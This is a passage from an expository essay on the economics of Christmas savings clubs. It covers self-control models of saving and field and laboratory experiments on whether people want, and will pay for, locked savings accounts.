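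Suppose a saver has $100 now and will receive nothing more before Christmas. She does not discount the future at all. She can leave what she doesn't spend in an ordinary account paying 5% over the period, or put $50 in a club that pays no interest and spend the other $50. At Christmas she spends whatever she has, so she needs no willpower then. With the ordinary account, her total satisfaction is

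ln(*c*) − *k*(100 − *c*)² + ln(1.05 × (100 − *c*))

and she chooses the *c* that makes this largest. The club gives her ln(50) + ln(50), or 7.824, whatever her *k*.

| Difficulty of holding back (*k*) | Spending now from the ordinary account | Total satisfaction, ordinary account | Total satisfaction, club |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | 7.873 | 7.824 |
| 0.00001 | $51.22 | 7.848 | 7.824 |
| 0.00002 | $52.38 | 7.825 | 7.824 |
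| 0.0002 | $65.56 | 7.534 | 7.824 |

The dominance argument applies to the first row, where holding back takes no effort and the two accounts differ only in interest. In the last row, the saver is much better off in the club and would still come out ahead if it returned only $38 of her $50.

Most of her gain in the last row is relief from effort. With the ordinary account, her satisfaction is 0.339 lower than that of a saver who finds holding back easy. About 0.102 of that loss comes from dividing her money badly, with $65.56 now and $36.16 at Christmas, and the remaining 0.237 comes from the effort of holding back. At the break-even point, where *k* is just above 0.00002, she would spend only about $2.40 too much without the club. Her bank balance would show almost no sign of a self-control problem, even though she would be willing to give up all the interest.

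This reason for wanting a lock differs from the one in Laibson's model, where the sophisticated saver pays for a lock because she expects to spend the money otherwise. Even people who would have kept their savings intact until December without a club could therefore have had reason to join.

The example shows that joining can be reasonable, but not that real members had a *k* of 0.0002. Nobody can observe *k* directly, and a small enough value would explain just as well why someone didn't join.

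### What got the next deposit to the bank

The club's value of 7.824 also depends on the $50 being out of reach before the saver decides what to spend. If she has the whole $100 in her hand and must take half of it to the bank, she first has to resist spending that half. The effort reduces the club's value by 0.0002 × 50², or 0.5, to 7.324, which is less than the ordinary account's 7.534.

Small deposits avoid much of this problem. Suppose the saver instead earns $2 a week for fifty weeks and pays $1 of it into the club each week. With the same *k*, the utility loss is only 0.0002 per deposit, or 0.01 for all fifty.

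The lock helps keep the later deposits as easy as the first. If she saved in an ordinary account and found her savings as tempting as her wages, she would have to resist $1 in the first week, $2 in the second and $50 in the last. The total effort would be more than 850 times as great as in the club, and she would surely give up long before Christmas. Treating savings as a less tempting mental account would make the difference smaller, but the lock would still make each later deposit easier as long as savings were at all tempting.

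Saving a dollar a week still takes some effort, and Shefrin now explains the deposits mainly by habit. He calls the club a "routinized savings habit", which people carry out automatically and so without willpower. Members who had not yet formed the habit may have relied more on guilt, since the coupon book showed them which payments they had missed.

Ainslie saw a resemblance between Thaler and Shefrin's mental accounts and the personal rules people make when they treat a choice as one of a series. A club that collected a dollar a week for fifty weeks turned saving into a series of fifty choices. Skipping one week would give a member reason to doubt that she would pay the next, so she might pay the dollar to protect the whole $50. But if she did miss a week, she might take it as proof that she had failed and stop altogether.

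Shefrin goes further and describes the clubs' inflexibility as "perceived rather than real", since members could leave. In his view, a club worked more by putting people in a certain frame of mind than by constraining them. This fairly describes the many clubs that charged nothing for early withdrawal in 1987, but not those that refused withdrawals before a set date.

Savers don't have to make deposits themselves if the money is taken before it reaches them. Some Americans have too much tax withheld from their wages so that they will get a large refund, which works much like a club that pays no interest. Save More Tomorrow, a retirement programme designed by Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, has employees agree months in advance to save part of their future pay rises. Shefrin reports that people who joined an early version increased their saving from 3% of pay to 11% in 28 months, although they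 could leave at any time. Inertia helps keep people saving in such schemes because they have to act to stop, whereas members of a club with a coupon book had to keep making deposits.

### Whether one self is enough

The calculations above don't require two selves, because the formula for satisfaction describes one person who enjoys spending and dislikes holding back. Shefrin derives it from the planner–doer model by working out how much willpower the planner needs for each level of spending, then subtracting the discomfort of using it from the enjoyment of spending. The resulting equation no longer includes a planner or a doer.

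Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, began with one person and asked what preferences would make her want fewer options. She chooses between menus, such as an account that allows withdrawals in July and one that doesn't. She rates each option on a menu by how good it is, *u*, and how tempting it is, *v*. The value of a menu is its highest *u* + *v* minus its highest *v*. This equals the *u* of the option she chooses, minus a penalty for resisting the most tempting one.

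Suppose waiting until December gives a saver a *u* of 120 and a *v* of 0, while spending in July gives her a *u* of 100 and a *v* of 10. With both options open, she waits, because the sum of *u* and *v* is 120 for December and 110 for July, but resisting July takes away 10 and leaves her with 110. A locked account gives her the full 120, so the lock is worth 10 to her even though she would have waited anyway. If July had a *v* of 30, she would give in and end up with 100, and the lock would be worth 20 to her.

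Gul and Pesendorfer's version therefore explains why someone would accept a worse account to have fewer options, without assuming an inner conflict between two agents. It explains the clubs' small deposits less well. Its cost of self-control is linear, so in the simplest case resisting $1 fifty times takes as much effort as resisting $50 once. Splitting up the deposits saves effort only if each extra dollar of restraint is harder than the last, as in Shefrin's formula. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine assumed this kind of rising cost in 2006, in a model with a patient long-run self and a series of short-sighted ones. They described it as in the spirit of Thaler and Shefrin's, and it too reduces to one person with a cost of self-control.

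Shefrin defends the two-part model with evidence from neuroscience. In a 2009 experiment, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned the brains of dieters as they chose between foods. A region associated with judging value was active in all of them, while a second region, which seems to regulate the first, was active only in those who weighed health against taste. This makes it plausible that self-control involves a separate process in the brain. But it doesn't show that the process has aims of its own, as the planner does in the model, and the experiment studied choices about food rather than saving.

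A model of one self with a cost of temptation is enough to explain who joined a club. The planner–doer model is still useful for thinking about how the clubs worked, because it makes it easier to see which self receives each benefit and when. A one-self model can include the umbrella as a small immediate pleasure, but the idea of looking for such a pleasure came from the planner–doer model.

### Compulsory pensions as a test

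Thaler and Shefrin's model makes a prediction about pensions that does not require knowing anyone's *k*. Suppose an employer starts putting part of a worker's pay into a pension. Under the standard theory, a worker who was already saving more than that amount should cut her other saving by the same amount, because the pension replaces it. Thaler and Shefrin predicted that she would cut it by less.

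The saver with a *k* of 0.0002 shows why. She saves $34.44 of her $100 in the ordinary account. If an employer put $20 of the $100 into a pension that also paid 5%, she would save another $20.26 from the remaining $80. Her own saving would fall by about $14, so her total saving would rise by about $6. A saver with a *k* of zero would cut her own saving by the full $20.

Thaler and Shefrin cited two American studies from 1965, by Phillip Cagan and George Katona, which found that people with employer pensions did not save less in other ways. This was weak support for their model, because people who like saving may look for jobs with pensions, and would then save more than others whatever effect the pension had.

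Danish tax records allow a better test. In *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts* (2014), Chetty, Friedman and colleagues used 41 million observations on savings to follow people whose employer pension contributions rose or fell when they changed jobs. They checked the results on workers who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs, and so had not left just to get a better pension. They estimated that each extra krone an employer contributed raised total saving by about 0.83 to 0.90 kroner. Tax subsidies for retirement accounts, by contrast, mainly led people to move money they had already saved.

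The prediction holds up well, but perhaps for a different reason. In the example, only about 30% of the pension contribution became extra saving, and resisting spending would have to take much more effort for the example to match the Danish figures. Chetty and colleagues attribute those figures to passivity. They classify about 85% of people as passive savers, who do not respond to subsidies and largely accept whatever contributions others make for them. The other 15%, the active savers, tend to be wealthier and are more likely to offset a change in contributions. People who find it easy to resist spending might behave like active savers, but so might people who pay more attention to their finances.

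Passivity can explain why a worker leaves her pension alone, whether or not she is tempted to spend it. It explains the clubs poorly, because members had to sign up each year and, before automatic transfers, bring in the money themselves.

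## Experiments on whether people want locked savings and will pay for them

Members joined Christmas clubs freely, but that doesn't show whether they wanted the lock or merely put up with it. Since the early 2000s, economists have tested this by offering people a restriction on its own, without perks such as an umbrella or a cup of coffee. The results depend heavily on what the lock costs. People may accept a free lock but refuse to pay for one, and those who do pay may still end up worse off.

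### Locks that cost nothing

The experiment most like a Christmas club began in 2003 at a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that paid 4% interest, the same as the bank's ordinary savings account. Clients picked a date or a target amount and could not withdraw before reaching it, except for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Of those offered the account, 202 people, or 28%, opened one, and nearly half of them were saving for a celebration such as Christmas, a birthday or a local fiesta.

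The survey had asked clients to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. Women who took the smaller sum only when it was immediate were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account. Among men the difference was small and could have been chance. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that women had more reason to look for a way to control their impatience because they usually managed the household's money. Some women may instead have been hiding money from relatives. Single women were at least as likely as married women to open the account, so hiding money from husbands can't be the whole explanation, but most single women there lived with their extended families and may have been hiding money from them.

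After a year, the average balance of people offered the locked account had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than that of people who heard nothing from the bank. The difference was roughly 80% of their average starting balance, though the estimate is imprecise. A third group received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts. The average gain over this group could have been due to chance, but people offered the locked account were clearly more likely than this group to increase their savings by at least 20%.

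So a substantial minority of people choose locked savings when the lock is free, which is enough to explain some of the membership of clubs that paid the passbook rate. But half of the Philippine accounts never received a deposit after the first 100 pesos. The account restricted withdrawals but didn't require further deposits, and only two of the 202 clients arranged automatic transfers. An American club gave its members a coupon for every week, and the lock might have helped them much less without the coupons. Most of the Philippine savers paid a small fee for a money box that only the bank could unlock. The box was easy to break open, so they may have wanted it as much for the routine of saving as for the barrier to spending.

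*Self Control and Commitment* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people prefer a strict lock to a loose one. In the first of two experiments, 495 American adults divided $50, $100 or $500 of the researchers' money between an account they could empty after the first week and one locked until a date they chose, up to a year away. The unlocked account paid 22% interest, more than a typical credit card charged, so that few people would gain by withdrawing the money to pay off debt. The researchers varied the locked account's interest rate and its rule on early withdrawals. People put the following shares of the money in the locked account.

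| Rule on early withdrawals | Locked account pays 21% | Locked account pays 22% | Locked account pays 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% penalty | 28% | 39% | 58% |
| 20% penalty | Not tested | 45% | About 60% |
| Not allowed | Not tested | 56% | About 60% |

When the locked and ordinary accounts paid the same interest, the strictest lock drew the most money. Beshears and colleagues explain that only sophisticated savers, who foresee their own present bias, have a reason to choose a locked account at the same rate, and they prefer a strict lock. An extra percentage point of interest also attracts naive savers and people without present bias. A strict lock deters these people, which seems to offset its appeal to sophisticated savers.

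The second experiment gave 550 people $100 each, and every account paid 22% interest. When people could use two locked accounts at once, they put 34% of the money in the one that forbade withdrawals and 16% in the one with a 10% withdrawal penalty. Another account allowed withdrawals in a financial emergency and let savers decide what counted as one. It drew less money than the strict account when each was the only locked account offered. Savers may have expected to invent emergencies, even though the account would have helped with a real one, such as a car breakdown. Inventing an emergency would have been harder at the Philippine bank, which asked for a hospital bill.

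If club members had the same tastes as the Americans in the experiment, a bank paying the passbook rate should have attracted more money by forbidding withdrawals. Yet many clubs in 1987 let members withdraw without charge. Either the members wanted something other than a lock, or the banks had missed an opportunity. The Americans in the experiment were also dividing money they had just been given, which is easier to lock away than wages. Those who locked up more showed no other signs of weak self-control, such as heavier use of credit cards.

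Karlan and Linden (2025), in *Loose knots*, compared stricter and looser limits on savings in a study of 136 primary schools in Uganda between 2009 and 2011. At 78 of the schools, pupils in the last three grades could save in a box that stayed locked until the end of term. The savings earned no interest while prices rose by about 10% a year. Half of these schools returned the savings in cash, and the other half in vouchers that pupils could spend only on school supplies and services. Pupils saved significantly more under the looser option, cash. Where the researchers had also held a meeting for parents, pupils in the cash schools had more school supplies and scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on tests, while the vouchers produced no such gains.

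Both Ugandan accounts locked the money for the same time, so the result doesn't contradict the American one. It suggests that people may welcome limits on when they can spend their savings but dislike limits on what they can buy. The American clubs set only the date, while British hamper schemes also restricted what savers could buy. The comparison with adults is loose because some of the money may have been the parents' and staff visited the schools every week to encourage saving.

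### Giving up money for a lock

The table also includes a small test of whether people will pay for a locked account. When the locked account paid one percentage point less interest than the ordinary one, it still drew 28% of the money. Someone who locked up that share of $500 for a full year gave up about $1.40. Zero-interest clubs offered a similar bargain, but the price here was so low that curiosity or a wish to please the researchers could explain the choice.

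Dairy farmers in central Kenya gave up much more. *Firm and Market Response to Saving Constraints* (Casaburi and Macchiavello, 2018) reports an experiment with a cooperative that collected milk daily and paid for it once a month. The cooperative offered 96 farmers daily payment at a 15% higher price for the coming month. Of these farmers, 86% kept the monthly payment, giving up about 13% of what they could have earned, although the average wait for the money was only two or three weeks. By comparison, a member of a zero-interest Christmas club gave up about 2.4% of what an ordinary account at 5% would have paid out in December.

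Many farmers may simply have wanted a lump sum, so the cooperative made a different offer to another 95. They could take monthly payment or decide each day whether to be paid then or at the end of the month, and they would get the higher price either way. Farmers who wanted a lump sum could get one under the flexible arrangement by choosing the end of the month every day. Monthly payment took away that daily choice without paying more, much as a zero-interest club restricts savers without paying them interest. Yet 93% of the farmers chose monthly payment.

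Pressure from relatives is a weaker explanation here than in the Philippines. The farmers chose in private and could have accepted the flexible arrangement without telling anyone. Some mentioned a spouse who wanted the money paid into the bank, but more said they were trying to reach a savings target or didn't trust themselves with cash.

Farmers may also have stuck with monthly payment because they were used to it. Casaburi and Macchiavello tested this with 55 farmers and local milk traders, who normally paid daily. When the researchers guaranteed payment, farmers chose to be paid monthly for at least some of their milk 90% of the time. Without the guarantee, the figure was only 14%, mostly because farmers feared that the trader would keep the money. Banks could offer Christmas clubs because customers trusted them to pay in December. Farepak's customers had trusted their agents too, but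 the company failed.

The Kenyan result is the best evidence that ordinary people will give up money to have their savings locked, but it comes from people who were likely to want this. Only about half the farmers in the area sold to the cooperative, and those who liked monthly payment had more reason to sell to it. Their demand was also limited, since in a smaller experiment with three litres of milk, about 80% chose daily payment when it was worth a third more than monthly payment.

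Elsewhere, people have mostly refused to pay for commitment. Ericson and Laibson's review of the experiments, *Intertemporal Choice* (2018), put the typical amount at zero. In one exception, Frank Schilbach's study of rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, about a third of the drivers gave up around 10% of their daily income so that part of their pay would depend on staying sober.

A 2015 laboratory study by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger shows the contrast between free and paid commitment most clearly. Participants divided work between one session and another weeks later. They put off more work when the first session was minutes away, as present bias predicts, but showed little such bias over cash payments. Commitment was popular only when it was free.

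On this evidence, the passbook-rate clubs of the 1980s are easy to explain, but the zero-interest clubs of the 1950s are not. However, the laboratory participants were making decisions about tedious work, not savings, and saw the price before they chose. Club members never had to hand over the interest they lost, and might not have known their rate. People may accept losing interest when they would refuse to pay the same amount as a fee.

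### Why so few people pay

If present bias is common, many people should want ways to bind themselves, and firms should be selling products that do this. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, observed that hardly any such products had reached the market without the help of behavioural economists or their students. The Christmas club is a large exception, although by the 1980s most clubs charged little or nothing for locking up savings.

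Laibson's answer was that commitment often isn't worth much, even to people who know they procrastinate. He imagined someone with a task that takes $0 to $40 worth of effort, depending on how busy she is that day. Each day of delay costs her another $5. Her β, the weight she gives to future costs relative to immediate ones, is 0.7. She does the task on the first day when the effort costs less than about $15, and her total cost, including delays, averages about $16. A deadline that made her do it on the first day would stop her procrastinating but raise her average cost to $20, because she could no longer wait for a quiet day.

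Suppose instead that each day of delay costs $15. Without a deadline, she loses $21.31 on average, so a deadline would save her $1.31. She would accept one if it were free, but not if it cost $5, which is Laibson's rough estimate for the trouble and expense of arranging a commitment. If she underestimated her bias and thought her β was 0.85, she would expect the deadline to save her only 4 cents. People like her would behave much as the people in the laboratory did.

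A lock is more useful for Christmas saving than for this task, because the date is fixed and a saver without an emergency gains nothing from being able to spend the money in July. That is why the saver in the earlier example would have given up as much as a sixth of her savings. The clubs also made commitment easy to arrange, since a member only had to sign up at a bank she probably already used. Laibson presented his result as an example rather than a general law, and left open how many situations make commitment valuable.

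People may also face enough restrictions already. Ericson and Laibson point out that American retirement accounts penalise early withdrawals and that employers set deadlines, so there may be little demand left for a product that only restricts its user. A household in 1955 had fewer such restrictions, which may be one reason clubs could then attract members without paying interest.

Savers who were naive about their own self-control problems could also have joined Christmas clubs. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) argued that naive people may still choose restrictive organisations whose members have done well in the past. A woman who saw her neighbour collect a cheque every December could want one too, without recognising that she had trouble saving on her own.

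### Savers who fail to follow through

*When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) reports another experiment on Mindanao, which tested an account much closer to a coupon book than the earlier Philippine one. All 913 participants, who lived in low-income areas, received a free ordinary account containing 100 pesos and help in drawing up a savings plan. Half could then open an account that committed them to weekly or fortnightly deposits, with a penalty of their own choosing if they defaulted. A quarter could open one that only restricted withdrawals, and the rest received no further offer. Neither commitment account paid extra interest, but 27% of those offered the instalment account opened it, as did 42% of those offered the account that restricted withdrawals.

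People offered the instalment account had saved 429 pesos more by their chosen goal date, about 130 days later on average, than those with no further offer. The withdrawal lock raised savings by only 148 pesos. But 55% of those who opened an instalment account defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came right after the account was opened, so few of these people had any savings to offset the penalty.

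John thinks that many people defaulted because they chose a penalty too small to keep them saving. Bad luck is unlikely to explain most of the defaults, because illness or lost work would have interrupted savings plans at every stage, and people mostly either stopped at once or finished. Those who seemed most aware of their present bias were less likely to open an account, but when they did, they chose larger penalties and defaulted less. People who were only slightly aware of it may have been the most at risk, because they saw that they needed help but not how much.

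People often failed with the simpler lock too. Of those who accepted it, 79% made no deposit after the opening one. Some had chosen a target amount instead of a date, so their money could stay locked until bank fees used it up.

Members of a typical American club lost much less by missing payments, usually no more than a few dollars or a bonus. Because the club paid out on a fixed date, a member who had saved only $30 still got it back before Christmas. By John's reasoning, though, such small penalties would have kept few people saving.

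Some people may accept a commitment without wanting one. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times over the next four weeks. The second option could never pay more than the first, yet 64% chose it when the target was eight visits, 49% when it was twelve and 32% when it was sixteen. Taken alone, these figures look like strong demand for self-control.

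The researchers then offered the same people contracts that paid $80 only if they went to the gym *fewer* than eight, twelve or sixteen times. Between 27% and 34% accepted. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less, and it is hard to see how both could serve the same person's plans. They conclude that part of the demand came from errors in judging what the contracts were worth. Fewer participants took the contracts to go more when the researchers told them how often they had actually gone and that members tended to overestimate their future visits.

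A contract under which people lost $80 if they missed a target of twelve visits raised attendance by about three and a half visits. But the researchers estimated that people who took it were $18.69 worse off on average, mainly because many missed the target and lost the money. They estimated average losses of $7.91 for a target of eight visits and $10.51 for a target of sixteen.

Random error can't explain all the savings results. It would tend to push choices towards an even split, but 93% of the Kenyan farmers refused the flexible arrangement. It also wouldn't explain why Americans put more money in an account as its lock became stricter. Random error is a more serious problem for the Philippine studies, where a minority accepted the lock and many of them hardly used it. The gym contracts were also easier to fail than a savings lock. If a club refused withdrawals until December, members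 needed no further willpower to protect the money already in it, although they still had to make the remaining deposits.

Mistakes should also become less common when people have to choose again. In the first Philippine experiment, 110 of the accounts locked until a set date reached it within the year, and savers left the money in and renewed the lock on all but one. These renewals may not show satisfaction, because many accounts held only the opening 100 pesos, which may not have been worth a trip to the bank. The American clubs were a harder test because they sent every member a cheque, so anyone who had joined by mistake only had to cash it and not sign up again.
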